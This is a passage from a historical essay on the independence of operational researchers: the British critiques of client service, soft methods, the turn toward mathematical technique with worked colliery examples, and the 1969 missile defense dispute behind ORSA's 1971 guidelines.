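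Nobody suppressed anything at Chat Moss, and there is no sign that Dyson wanted to challenge Pearson. Dyson also had a university salary and did not depend on Pearson for more work, whereas analysts in a consultancy depended on their clients. Rosenhead later worked for Beer's firm, Sigma, where the staff stood and applauded when a partner brought in a contract. Some of the projects were mundane, he told The Santiago Boys, but the firm "could only do the work it was paid to do".

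Staff analysts had a steadier income than consultants, but their employer owned the results. Dyson had spent the late 1960s at the glassmaker Pilkington, working out how to cut about 100 sizes of car windscreen from four or so sizes of stock sheet. Let *x*<sub>j</sub> be the number of times the cutters use pattern *j*, *a*<sub>ij</sub> the number of pieces of size *i* that the pattern yields, and *d*<sub>i</sub> the number of those pieces that customers have ordered. The model looks for the plan that uses the least stock while filling every order:

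*a*<sub>i1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>i2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … ≥ *d*<sub>i</sub>, for each size *i*.

The plan that wasted the least glass could spread one order over many patterns, and half-finished orders then clogged the warehouse. Dyson and his colleagues therefore wrote a method that put the patterns in a convenient sequence, even if this sometimes wasted more glass. So an analyst could get a company to change one of its aims when that aim conflicted with another.

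Some tension with the managers and schedulers remained, which Dyson thinks the analysts might have eased by involving them more formally. The work improved the warehouse and strengthened Pilkington's position in licensing talks with an American firm. Dyson's thesis stayed under embargo for seven years, though Pilkington let him publish two articles from it. A company has ordinary commercial reasons for such secrecy, but secrecy also lets it choose which results outsiders see.

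### The British criticisms of 1980 to 1982

By 1980 many British operational researchers thought their profession was in crisis. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* links this partly to the end of the long postwar boom, when companies cut or abolished their operational research groups. Academics were keener to debate the crisis than practitioners were, and most Americans stayed out of it, apart from a few such as Russell Ackoff. In *Operational research and ethics*, Ormerod and Ulrich (2013) distinguish several complaints that are often confused, three of which concern the people analysts served.

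Jonathan Rosenhead and Colin Thunhurst argued in 1982 that the profession failed people who could not pay for it. Skilled analysts, computers and good data are expensive, so only rich and powerful organizations can buy them, and analysts study the problems of those who hire them. A company planning to close a factory can hire analysts to model the closure, but the factory's workers have no model of their own to challenge it with. By their argument, the profession would add to the advantages of those who already had most even if no analyst were biased or timid.

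The argument is weakest in assuming that a rich client's gain does nothing for anyone else. The coal board and the Treasury were rich clients too, and the public had some claim on both. The premise about cost is better supported, since the commission found in 1986 that most analysts worked in-house, which left few to work for clients without money.

Malcolm Dando and Peter Bennett complained in 1981 that operational research supported the managerial status quo and had no radical intent. On this argument, managers decide what counts as a problem, and analysts accept the managers' objectives and look for better ways to meet them. If the analysts succeed, the existing arrangement works better and people have less reason to change it. The peat bog fits this description well. But improving an organization does not always preserve its existing arrangements. The Project CLEAR analysts, for example,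 had strengthened the case against segregation while arguing entirely from the Army's own aims. Gordon had used the same method for socialist planning, which suggests that the pull towards the status quo came from the client rather than the method.

In 1980, Samuel Eilon had nearly the opposite worry. He thought top decision makers in government and industry no longer listened to operational researchers, who had settled for providing a technical service. The people at the top of an organization make its most important decisions, so analysts who work further down can only improve the details of what others have decided. An analyst confined to stock levels or crane times may be free to disagree about them but have no say in larger decisions.

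Eilon assumes that analysts once had this access. Blackett had it at the Admiralty, as did a few others in defense. But if Rosenhead is right that analysts in British industry started out among the production controllers, most civilian groups had no such position to lose. The larger claim that operational research gave up its independence after 1945 therefore fits industry less well. Bernal and Johnson had hoped for much of what the critics thought was lost there, but companies had never granted it.

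The critics also wanted different remedies. Eilon wanted analysts to be closer to people in power, while Rosenhead and Thunhurst wanted more analysts to work for people without power. An operational research group that won the chairman's confidence would satisfy Eilon but slightly worsen the imbalance that troubled Rosenhead and Thunhurst.

Many practitioners saw nothing wrong with serving a client. A manager knows the operation, has authority over it and must answer for the outcome, while the analyst has not been appointed to decide the purpose of a steelworks or a peat bog. An analyst who substitutes other aims without saying so misleads the client. Jones describes practitioners as helping clients to deal with their own problems, partly by teaching them skills they can use later. Wartime analysts had accepted much the same duty under Harold Larnder's rules, and few people think worse of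 them for doing so.

This is a good defense of the individual analyst but a weaker one of the profession. A lawyer may serve a client honorably, and it may still matter that poor people cannot afford lawyers. Ormerod and Ulrich also point out that almost everyone agreed on the aim in wartime, and that analysts who moved into industry went on assuming society supported their work, although people now disagreed about ends as well as means. They propose asking whether an analyst could still justify a proposal from the position of everyone who will have to live with the consequences. Serving the client is easiest to defend when the client bears most of those consequences, and harder when they fall on people who had no part in the study.

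### Soft methods and community work

One remedy was to bring the client's aims into the discussion. British academics developed methods they called soft operational research, in which a group defines a problem and chooses what to do without building and solving a numerical model. The methods were meant for cases where the people involved disagree about what the problem is. The analyst brings the parties together, helps them set out how each sees the situation, often as a map of causes and effects, and works with them towards steps they can accept. Since more people take part, they can argue about the organization's aims as well as how to achieve them.

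Soft methods can also leave the manager's aim unchanged. The peat bog study had much in common with them, since it used no numbers and involved the operations staff throughout, yet it kept the aim the manager had set. The client normally still pays for the exercise and has a large say in who attends. For reasons like these, some academics, including Werner Ulrich, thought soft methods did not go far enough and wanted analysts to examine the ethics of a project openly.

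Others doubted that numbers were the obstacle. Dyson remembers a meeting at Shell in the 1970s where a speaker, probably Rosenhead, showed how badly a mathematical model handled a messy problem. Dyson objected that the model was a poor one, and that people could use a better one to explore the problem rather than dictate an answer. His remarks "were not well received". He had a point, because the managers at United Steel had used a numerical simulation to explore a problem.

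Soft methods were much more successful in universities than outside them. Ormerod and Ulrich reported in 2013 that after 30 to 40 years practitioners still did not widely use even the best-known ones, and mostly dealt with ethical questions by instinct as they came up. Low use does not prove that the methods failed when people tried them. But analysts need managers to hire them, and a manager who wants a quick answer has little reason to pay for a discussion of whether it was the right question.

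The other remedy was to work for different clients. In community operational research, analysts helped groups that could not have paid a consultant, often using soft methods because these needed less advanced mathematics. This answered Rosenhead and Thunhurst directly, but the work still needed funding. In 1988 the Operational Research Society backed a community unit at Northern College, an adult education college near Barnsley. In 1993 Jones listed the community alongside industry, defense and government as a place where people practiced operational research. Community operational research remained a small part of the profession, whose members worked mainly for their own employers.

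Rosenhead later used soft methods for a much larger client, the Venezuelan government. Jorge Giordani, a Venezuelan professor of planning who had visited Rosenhead's department in London, became Hugo Chávez's planning minister and invited him to help. Rosenhead went almost every year, often with John Friend, who had pioneered one of the methods. Ministry officials led groups, made up mostly of state governors and senior mayors, through the problems of their regions so that the groups could agree on a plan for each state. The government only partly implemented the work, and Rosenhead does not call it a resounding success. The work also depended on Giordani. When Chávez dismissed him for a time, Rosenhead's visits stopped.

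## How university training and mathematical technique changed the profession

Training could narrow an analyst's questions before the analyst had met a client, and managers could narrow them later by deciding which studies to pay for. The wartime scientists had trained in physics, biology or mathematics and learned operational research on the job. From the 1950s, students could take degrees in operational research, and much of what they learned was mathematics that the wartime sections had hardly used.

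### Societies, journals and degrees

The British club of 1948, which became the Operational Research Society in 1953, started the field's first journal, *Operational Research Quarterly*, in 1950. Patrick Blackett wrote the opening article. According to Gass and Assad's *History of Operations Research* (2011), he thought the wartime work had been new partly because its investigators were comparatively free to seek their own problems.

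American analysts founded the Operations Research Society of America in 1952, and it began publishing the journal *Operations Research* the same year. The Institute of Management Sciences followed in 1953 and soon had its own journal. Management science meant applying mathematical models to managers' decisions, and it overlapped so much with operational research that people came to treat the two as one field. The two societies merged in 1995 to form INFORMS.

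MIT taught the first operational research course, on nonmilitary applications, in 1948, according to OR/MS Today's *10 Facts About the Origins of Operations Research* (2023). The first degree was a master's from the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland. INFORMS's *Case Western Reserve University (Case Institute of Technology)* dates the Case program to 1951 and its first two master's degrees to 1955, the year MIT awarded the first doctorate. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Department of Operations Research* claims that the school had the first American educational program in the field. The school's curriculum also dates from 1951, so which came first may depend on what counts as a program.

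Two philosophers, C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, led the Case group, which grew from 6 faculty members to 30 by 1957. Their students worked on real projects in teams with professors and people from the sponsoring organization. *West Churchman and Operations Research* calls this arrangement the Case model. At MIT, Philip Morse supported graduate students in physics, mathematics and engineering with two small grants from the Navy and Army research offices. Sponsors therefore helped pay for academic training from the beginning, though a grant for students gives a sponsor less control over the results than a contract for a particular study.

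### Methods from outside the field

Morse and his wartime deputy, the chemist George Kimball, wrote the first book on the methods of operational research. The Navy kept it secret from 1946 until 1951. Gass and Assad point out that it deals with queues only in a problem about arranging wash tubs at a field kitchen, and that it contains no linear programming, because nobody had yet invented it.

By the mid-1950s analysts were adopting linear programming, queueing theory and inventory theory, none of which had begun as operational research. William Thomas recounts in OR/MS Today that within a few years these methods largely defined the field. Blackett disliked the change. In 1951 he had already described advanced probability theory as "something one has to know about in order to avoid having to use it". He thought a wise analyst looked for results so obvious that they needed no elaborate statistics.

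Queueing theory came from telephone engineers, who needed to know how many lines an exchange should have. In the simplest case, customers arrive at random at a single counter, and the time each one takes is random too. If the clerk is busy for a fraction *r* of the time, the average number of people waiting or being served is *r* / (1 − *r*). That is 4 people when the clerk is busy 80 percent of the time, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. Without the mathematics, it is hard to guess that a manager who tries to eliminate the clerk's last idle minutes will create a very long queue.

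Inventory theory deals with how much stock to hold and when to reorder it. *Rules of Action* (Klein, 2007) traces over a decade of American military-funded research on the theory to a 1951 article in the economics journal *Econometrica*, written for the Navy's Logistics Project. So the armed services helped turn the field towards mathematics by paying for general methods, not by objecting to anyone's findings.

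Linear programming also began with a military problem. After the war the mathematician George Dantzig had several job offers, and his Pentagon colleagues hoped an interesting problem would keep him there. He recalls in INFORMS's *George Dantzig* that they suggested mechanizing the Air Force's planning, which its staff did by hand. The Air Force called a schedule of the steps needed for an operation a "program". Dantzig had a mathematical model of such programs by June 1947 and devised the simplex method for solving it that August.

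Planners could not compare every possible plan, since there are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to assign just 70 people to 70 jobs. Before Dantzig, they followed rules that senior people laid down. He replaced these with an objective function, a formula that gives every plan a single score. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) reports that he counted this among his three main early contributions.

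### A small linear program

Suppose a colliery can dig coal from an old seam and a new one. Coal from the old seam earns a profit of £1 a ton and coal from the new seam £2. Let *x* and *y* be the number of thousands of tons that the colliery digs each week from the old and new seams. The shaft can lift 10,000 tons a week. The colliery also has 24 machine-days a week, and a thousand tons takes one machine-day in the old seam, where miners do more of the work by hand, and three in the new seam. The manager wants the most profitable plan:

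maximize *x* + 2*y* (profit, in thousands of pounds)

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 10 (the shaft),

*x* + 3*y* ≤ 24 (the machines),

and *x*, *y* ≥ 0.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area, and at least one of the most profitable plans must lie at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner for as long as profit rises. Starting from no production, the analyst first increases output from the new seam, which earns more per ton, until it uses all the machine time at 8,000 tons and a profit of £16,000. Moving some machine time to the old seam then raises profit until the shaft is also full, with 3,000 tons from the old seam and 7,000 from the new. Profit is now £17,000, and shifting more production to the old seam would reduce it.

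The analyst can also prove that no better plan exists. Adding half the shaft constraint to half the machine constraint gives *x* + 2*y* ≤ 5 + 12 = 17, so no plan that respects both limits can earn more than £17,000. A manager who dislikes the answer has to dispute the figures or the aim, because the reasoning is valid.

Now suppose that each thousand tons a week employs 30 miners in the old seam and 10 in the new. The best plan depends on what the colliery is for:

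| Aim | Old seam (tons) | New seam (tons) | Weekly profit | Miners employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profit | 3,000 | 7,000 | £17,000 | 160 |
| Most jobs | 10,000 | 0 | £10,000 | 300 |
| Most profit with at least 200 jobs | 5,000 | 5,000 | £15,000 | 200 |

Nothing in the mathematics makes one of these aims better than the others. An analyst who is told to maximize profit can find the plan that does so, and prove that it is the best, without thinking about jobs. This can happen even if the manager never discouraged the subject, because the calculation doesn't require employment figures. A student who has solved a hundred such exercises, each with the objective already given, may stop noticing that somebody chose it.

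However, the same method can help people argue about aims. Comparing the first and third plans shows that 40 extra jobs would cost £2,000 a week in profit, or £50 a week for each job. A union or a minister could use that figure if someone asked the analyst for it. Dantzig's objective function also made aims easier to challenge than when they were implicit in a list of rules from above.

Some mathematicians went on to study how aims are chosen. In the summer of 1948 the economist Kenneth Arrow heard people at RAND discussing how to define the value of military technologies to the nation. According to Thomas, these discussions led to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem makes it harder to assume that a nation or company has a single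 objective for an analyst to maximize. It became a foundation of research in political science, while analysts in industry continued to take their objectives from managers.

### How quickly American research turned to theory

Academic operational research turned from practical problems to theory in less than ten years, although critics often describe a slow drift. Most articles in the 1952 volume of *Operations Research* dealt with applications. *Drift or Shift?* (Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp, 2003) classified 300 randomly chosen articles from six leading journals, published in three periods between 1958 and 2000, and counted an article as theoretical if it used no data from a real organization. Theory made up 77 percent of the North American articles in 1958 to 1962 and 70 percent in 1996 to 2000, so there was no drift toward theory over those four decades.

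British authors wrote much less theory, which accounted for only 3 of their 15 articles sampled from the earliest period. A report in *The Economist*, quoted in OR/MS Today's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009), described a similar difference at a 1957 conference in Oxford, where the Americans talked more about elaborating techniques and the British more about practical cases. Six of the 12 British articles sampled from the late 1990s were theoretical, but 12 articles are too few to establish a trend.

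Degrees in operational research cannot have caused much of the American change, because the first students graduated in 1955. People outside universities also wrote theory. They wrote over 40 percent of the North American articles in the earliest period, and 77 percent of their articles were theoretical. Some of these probably came from RAND, because it employed Dantzig and many other mathematicians and protected them from routine requests. If so, RAND used the freedom the Air Force had given it to produce abstract mathematics as well as arguments about bombers.

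Journals are also an imperfect guide to what analysts did. Denizel and colleagues note that British applied work was easier to publish because it often concerned a whole industry or the public sector. A practical study for one American company was more likely to go unpublished because it could reveal the company's secrets, which a theorem would not. American practice may therefore have been less theoretical than the work published in American journals.

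### Ackoff's argument

Ackoff helped build the academic profession and later became its best-known critic. He was president of the American society in 1956 and 1957 and wrote an early textbook with Churchman and a colleague. In 1978 he gave two papers at the British society's conference in York. The first, *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), begins with the damage he thought universities had done to practice.

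He argued that once universities defined operational research by its techniques, managers placed analysts wherever those techniques were useful. Companies broke up central groups and moved analysts down into departments, away from the executives who dealt with the whole organization. An analyst who schedules machines for a production department is unlikely to hear about a decision to close the factory.

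The mix of disciplines also disappeared. A wartime section might include a physicist, a biologist and an astronomer, who would each see a problem differently. Graduates of the same program had learned the same ways of setting up a problem, so they were less likely to question one another's starting assumptions.

Ackoff then turned to optimization. He thought managers face what he called messes, which are sets of problems that affect one another, keep changing and often involve people who want different things. Analysts take one problem out of the mess, predict the conditions and calculate the best response, but that response is best only within the model and only while the predicted conditions last. If the old seam's profit rose from £1 to just over £2 a ton, the most profitable plan would be to stop digging the new seam, even if the colliery had just invested in it. An analyst can check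 how far prices could move before the plan changed, but this does not help with a development that nobody thought to include in the model.

Finally, he rejected the claim that analysts were objective because they left values out. An analyst who maximizes the colliery's profit has accepted the manager's judgment about the miners' jobs. Ackoff thought objectivity had to come from open discussion among people with different values. The second paper proposed that analysts help an organization's members design the future they wanted and plan for it themselves, and that universities teach students how people in organizations work.

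Ackoff's arguments about optimization and objectivity hold up well, and the colliery example illustrates both. His account of causes is weaker. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003) quotes a passage in which he held academics and the professional societies "primarily responsible" for the decline and accepted a share of the blame, since he had helped to start both. In 1962 he had called for more professors and students to devote themselves exclusively to research in the field, and warned that managers would otherwise treat it as a mere tool. Universities largely took this advice, but by his own later account managers still came to treat the field as a tool.

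### Replies to Ackoff

Rolfe Tomlinson, who had run operational research at Britain's National Coal Board, answered Ackoff at the society's conference the following year. Tomlinson (1980), in *Doing Something About the Future*, argues that critics had judged the field from books and articles, though most of its work was done by teams inside organizations and never published. He also defended teaching mathematics that students would never use in a calculation, on the grounds that studying queueing theory, for example, gives them a useful understanding of how queues behave.

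Tomlinson had some evidence that good groups did more than apply techniques. In another lecture, *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis* (1981), he reported that only 15 percent of the Coal Board group's tasks over several years had consisted of solving a defined problem. Most of the rest helped managers understand their situation. He agreed with Ackoff that labelling the work as mathematical technique would turn it into a service function "safely remote from policy questions".

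But Tomlinson was defending the analysts' usefulness, not their independence. He described analysts in a successful group as part of the management team, and was impatient with scientists who asked how this affected their objectivity. A group this close to management may hear about every important decision and still find it awkward to oppose one. As a former head of the Coal Board's group, Tomlinson also had an interest in its reputation.

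Thomas thinks analysts competed better with new mathematical tools than with general scientific method, which can be read as a later reply to Ackoff. He sees a strong case that the profession could not have kept its vitality without those tools. He also credits the theorists with making unstated considerations explicit. For example, quality inspectors had long sensed that they could stop testing a batch early when the result looked clear, and the statistician Abraham Wald turned this intuition into a rigorous test.

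This explains the success of linear programming better than the success of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In his essay for CASTAC, Thomas concedes that such work was almost always too abstract to apply. Scholars pursued it because they found it interesting, and universities rewarded them for it. His argument is also compatible with much of Ackoff's, because mathematics may have enabled the profession to survive while narrowing the questions its members asked.

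Ackoff had expected operational research to die slowly unless it changed. About twenty years later, Michael Pidd, a professor at Lancaster University and president of the British society, checked Ackoff's predictions in *The futures of OR* (2001). He found that the field had survived, partly by changing in ways Ackoff wanted, since British academics had developed soft methods similar to Ackoff's proposals. Pidd thought Ackoff had been wrong to see no strategic role for advanced mathematics, because companies now relied on large optimization models to set changing prices. He agreed with Ackoff that universities should not teach techniques in isolation, but pointed out that most British graduate programs already included projects in real organizations.

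Ackoff was more accurate about the dispersal of groups. In 1986 a commission of the British society considered whether analysts might be absorbed into departments such as marketing and finance under other job titles, but thought this unlikely. By 2001 Pidd believed that something close to this had happened. Graduates of his department were finding work in banking, health, railways and retailing, but few of their jobs had "operational research" in the title.

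Research for the society in the 1990s found that companies were closing central groups mainly because of privatization and competition, though some groups had also promoted their services poorly inside the company. Large groups in government departments were thriving. Ackoff's explanation mostly does not account for the closures, since the government would have privatized coal and steel even if universities had taught less mathematics.

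### Training and the ability to leave

Of the five parts of independence, training most directly affected the choice of questions. Ackoff complained that practitioners "sought, selected and distorted" problems so they could use their favorite techniques. Such analysts limit their own questions, but may feel entirely free. Training may also have made analysts worse at using their access to evidence. Blackett's colleagues had to work out what the records meant, while students whose exercises come with all the numbers get little practice in doubting them. The Case projects were meant to prevent this, though they also got students used to working on a sponsor's problem.

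University posts made disagreement safer. Ackoff and several of the British critics of client service were professors, so they could attack their own field without losing a client or a job. But a professor's career depended on publishing. The 1978 American essay *OR/MS* complained that a third generation of faculty cared more about publishing results than solving practical problems. Professors therefore had less and less reason to study what sponsors were doing, even though they were the people safest from pressure by sponsors.

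The effect of university training on people's freedom to leave an employer is harder to judge. A wartime scientist on loan could go back to physics or biology, where air marshals had no influence. Someone trained only in operational research had no earlier profession to return to, and usually had to find another employer that wanted the same kind of service. That employer might ask the old one for a reference.

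On the other hand, many employers wanted people with these skills. Dantzig's job offers in 1946 had encouraged the Pentagon to find him a problem he liked, and in 1952 he moved to RAND. The graduates Pidd described could move between industries far more easily than a specialist in coastal radar. A career in the field probably made it easier to leave a particular sponsor but harder to stop depending on sponsors. Analysts of secret weapons had fewer choices, because few organizations did such work and the analysts could not show their best studies to anyone else. These conclusions rest on the jobs available, not on a count of analysts who quarrelled with a sponsor and left.

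Something like the wartime system of loans survived at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where Tomlinson was working in 1979. National scientific bodies from 17 countries governed it, and most of its researchers came for a year or two before returning to their permanent employers. Of the 22 people who worked in his section that year, only one had trained as an operational researcher and one as a management scientist. The others included a psychiatrist, a space engineer and an explosives chemist. Tomlinson valued the mixture, but he found building a team a nightmare, because recruiting took a long and unpredictable time and recruits might not turn up.

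## Whom the analyst answers to: the 1971 guidelines and the missile defense dispute

Doctors and lawyers under pressure from an employer can cite their profession's rules, and the employer usually cannot hire someone outside the profession instead. Operational researchers had no such protection, although the Operations Research Society of America had given itself some of the powers needed to provide it. Its 1952 charter made professional standards one of its purposes, and its 1961 constitution provided for an Ethics and Grievance Committee. Hugh Miser, who edited the society's journal, wrote in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* that the committee's business was mainly "to be ready in case of need" until 1969, when a dispute over missile defense required it to act.

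### The Senate debate of 1969

An antiballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. Paul Doty's *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) traces the American argument over building one to 1959, when the Secretary of Defense made the Army responsible for missile defense. At a meeting in January 1967, President Johnson asked all the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a defense of the whole country against Soviet missiles would work and whether to deploy it, and they all said no. That September Robert McNamara nevertheless announced a lighter system, Sentinel, to stop a possible Chinese attack.

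Public opposition grew when the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. On 14 March 1969 President Nixon announced that much the same equipment, renamed Safeguard, would protect the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. That August the administration won the critical test in the Senate by 51 to 50, counting the vice president's vote. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a 1982 retrospective, calls this the first debate to explore the technical arguments for such a decision fully in public.

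Many of the scientists who opposed Safeguard had advised or worked for the government. George Rathjens had directed the division of the Institute for Defense Analyses that served the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, and by 1969 he was a professor at MIT. He knew how the Pentagon analyzed weapons, but it no longer paid his salary. Doty writes that many government experts were unable to oppose the deployment while in office and quickly joined the public campaign against it after they left.

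Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, was the most prominent analyst on the other side. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), he supplied most of the supporting analysis from outside the administration. The federation's newsletter took a side in the dispute, and several leading opponents of Safeguard signed its criticisms. But it also reprinted evidence that the two sides had unequal help. In a letter about Sentinel, the Secretary of the Army had proposed finding outside scientists to write favorable articles and promised them "all possible assistance".

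### Wohlstetter's request

On 8 November 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the society to consider "some aspects of professional conduct" in the debate. He was a member, but the people he complained about were not. Three days later, the society's council agreed to look into the matter. It then invited Rathjens and two of his MIT colleagues, Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, to take part. They refused to submit to an organization that their chief opponent belonged to and they did not. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist whom the inquiry also criticized, first heard of it when he received the report.

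Six members of the society carried out the inquiry: Caywood, Berger, Engel, Magee, Miser and Thrall (Engel, 2001, *Ethics in the practice of operations research*). So when Miser answered the report's critics as editor, he was also defending his own work.

The council's 13 members voted 8 to 5 in May 1971 to publish the report. Two of the eight had helped to draft it. The dissenters argued that the society should not take on the "quasi-judicial function" of investigating individuals. They pointed out that the committee had lacked full access to the evidence, had no power to subpoena anyone, and had started without ground rules.

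*Guidelines for the practice of operations research* (1971) filled the September issue of *Operations Research*, and its catalogue entry gives its length as 136 pages. Only 11 of these contained the guidelines. Most of the argument that followed was about an appendix of more than 60 pages that examined the 1969 testimony. Saul Gass, a longtime member of the society, asked why the report had such an "innocuous" title.

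### What the guidelines ask of an analyst

Much of the guidance concerns an analyst's work for a client. According to one passage, which the physicist Richard Garwin quoted in his letter to the journal, an analyst who "wishes to disagree publicly with a client" faces "a difficult ethical position". Garwin complained that the guidelines raised such questions without dealing with them. An analyst whose sponsor had suppressed an unfavorable finding would already know the position was difficult and want to know whether the profession thought it right to speak out.

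The guidelines are firmer on method. Doty quotes their advice that analysts "check the sensitivity of the results to variations in assumptions and inputs". This means changing an uncertain figure and seeing whether the preferred option changes too. The check can help a client and still be unwelcome, because it may show that the client's favorite weapon is best only if its designers' estimates are right.

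A separate part of the guidelines covers the "adversary process," the committee's term for analysts appearing on opposing sides at a congressional hearing or in court. Robert Kaiser, a member who strongly supported the guidelines, wrote that this part told analysts to make sure their work was sound and to let their adversaries have it. He thought this advice was inadequate because an analyst who becomes an advocate enters a contest in which emotions count, and he found nothing in the guidelines to prepare analysts for that.

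Sharing an analysis with an opponent also serves the public, since outsiders can then see which assumptions led two experts to different answers. But secrecy made the duty to share uneven in defense work, because an outside critic could publish everything while an official could withhold a calculation.

The Institute of Management Sciences, the other American society for the field, discussed the guidelines in its journal the following year. Churchman (1972), in *Preface to the Discussion of the ORSA Guidelines*, suggested that the institute's members might be interested in the rules rather than the missile dispute. Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, reported rereading the rules several times and admiring their "perspicacity". But Peters, Nelson and colleagues (1972), in *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, used a story and a poem to argue that the rules would permit inhumane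 behavior. Russell Ackoff let his students reply in his place (Noad, Prasow and colleagues, 1972) because they had "had their hackles up" since the guidelines appeared.

Analysts in industry had less reason to care. W. A. Golomski, who had spent 20 years in nonmilitary work, told *Operations Research* that he found the report of little use.

### The calculation in dispute

The most dramatic disagreement in the report concerned what share of Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter estimated about 5 percent, and Rathjens estimated about 25 percent.

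The basic formula is simple. Suppose an attacker aims *k* warheads at a silo, and each has a probability *p* of destroying it, regardless of what happens to the others. The silo survives only if every warhead fails, so

chance of survival = (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With two warheads per silo, a *p* of 0.78 leaves 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5 percent, of the silos intact, and a *p* of 0.50 leaves 25 percent. Neither man used these values, which only illustrate how a moderate difference in one assumption can multiply the number of surviving silos by five.

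The estimates started from a large Soviet missile, the SS-9. The administration suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 of them by the mid-1970s, each carrying three five-megaton warheads, and other estimates went up to 500. With 420 missiles, the Soviets would have 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos, not much more than one each, so the results depended heavily on what happened when a missile failed. Wohlstetter assumed that a single warhead had a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. He also assumed that the Soviets could reprogram their missiles, meaning that they could notice a failure and quickly send another missile to the same target.

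An invented failure rate shows why reprogramming mattered. Suppose one warhead in five never arrives, which leaves 1,008. With perfect reprogramming, the Soviets can get one working warhead to each of the 1,000 silos, and 50 silos survive, or 5 percent. Without it, they have to choose all their targets beforehand. With the same force, they can aim two warheads at each of 260 silos and one at each of the other 740. Each warhead then has a 76 percent chance of arriving and destroying its silo, and about 193 silos survive, or 19 percent.

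Rathjens considered reprogramming the main difference between his estimate and Wohlstetter's. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, who defended the committee's report in the journal, denied this. They wrote that Wohlstetter had also run the calculation without reprogramming, using the one-megaton warheads that Rathjens assumed and more of them on each missile. The result was essentially the same, and they said Wohlstetter's opponents had never addressed it.

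The committee found that Wohlstetter had done his calculation correctly and that Rathjens had made errors. Howard Margolis, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses who had written a long study of the debate, thought both men had pushed their case too far. In a paper that the Federation of American Scientists excerpted, he said Rathjens had given an overstated impression of Minuteman's safety and Wohlstetter had "made the most of it". The committee did not mention that Rathjens had publicly retreated two months before the Senate voted. Margolis also thought some of the committee's criticisms were trivial. For example, it faulted Rathjens for saying he had used a chart together with some published data, when either would have been enough.

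Doty pointed out that two people using the same assumptions would have got the same answer with high school mathematics. Philip Morse, the society's first president, thought the precision was meaningless without wartime data on the weapons.

### Why the calculation could not settle the decision

Even if only 5 percent of the silos would survive, senators still had to decide whether that justified Safeguard. Enough American bombers and submarines might survive to deter an attack. Safeguard might not save many silos, or something else might save them more cheaply. In *Safeguard and National Priorities*, Senator Edmund Muskie also wanted to weigh the system against domestic needs.

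Suppose, again only for illustration, that Safeguard could stop 200 warheads in the earlier example, where the Soviets had 420 missiles and perfect reprogramming. Then 808 warheads would get through, and about 232 silos would survive instead of 50. But if the Soviets built 80 more missiles, 1,200 working warheads would arrive, 1,000 would get through, and the number of surviving silos would fall back to 50. The administration thought the Soviets might build 50 of these missiles a year, so the Soviets could undo Safeguard's benefit in less than two years.

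The opponents made this argument with better technical knowledge. Garwin wrote that Safeguard would be unnecessary against a small Soviet force and overwhelmed by a large one. If the range between those sizes was narrow, the Soviets would have trouble building a force that Safeguard could usefully resist, even if they tried. They could also attack the few large radars on which the system depended. Doty thought a force of about 500 missiles was the best possible case for Safeguard, and criticized the committee for not mentioning it.

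The committee replied to the general argument that opponents had neglected how the United States could expand Safeguard in response to Soviet expansion. Hoeber and McGarvey agreed that it made no sense to let the Soviet force grow while holding the American defense fixed. This is a fair point, and it changes the question to which side could add to its forces more cheaply. The survival formula does not compare those costs. But Garwin thought Congress had to judge the system it was being asked to buy. He wrote that a climber who needs 300 feet of rope has been cheated if he is sold 200, even if the shop stocks longer ropes.

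The committee conceded much of this on the last two pages of its analysis. It said the administration seemed to have avoided "the basic issue in the analysis of defenses", which was how easily an enemy could counter them. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, said the committee had known that its subject was limited, and that examining all the testimony would have been far beyond its means.

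Doty objected that examining only the danger to Minuteman favored the scientists who supported Safeguard. They had mostly argued that Minuteman was in danger, while the opponents had mostly argued that Safeguard would not protect it. The committee thus left out most of the opponents' case, and could find them careless about the danger without considering whether they were right that Safeguard would fail to protect Minuteman.

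Wohlstetter also influenced the choice of subject. Three prominent opponents, George Kistiakowsky, Herbert Scoville and Herbert York, wrote that his letter had suggested the narrower issues and that the council had cut those passages from the published version. Miser replied that the MIT scientists had received the complete letter in 1969. His reply answers the charge that the society hid the letter from the accused, but the society's own members still read a version without the passages.

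### Unequal burdens of proof

Critics also thought the committee had demanded more proof from the opponents than from Wohlstetter. He had assumed that the Soviets could reprogram their missiles, though neither side had shown that they could. The committee accepted the assumption because he had not claimed that anyone already had the technique, and it spent nine pages explaining how the technique might work.

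Panofsky had doubted that the Soviets could destroy the bombers and the Minuteman missiles in one coordinated attack. Submarine missiles could reach the bomber bases quickly, but long-range missiles would take about half an hour to reach the silos, so the United States would have time to launch Minuteman. To prevent a launch, the Soviets would have to "pin down" Minuteman by exploding submarine warheads above the silos. The committee said anyone who doubted that such an attack was possible must consider all reasonable tactics and "demonstrate that none of them will succeed". Hoeber and McGarvey thought the attack feasible and compared its coordination to Japan's in December 1941. Garwin complained that nobody had proposed a specific tactic for the doubters to refute.

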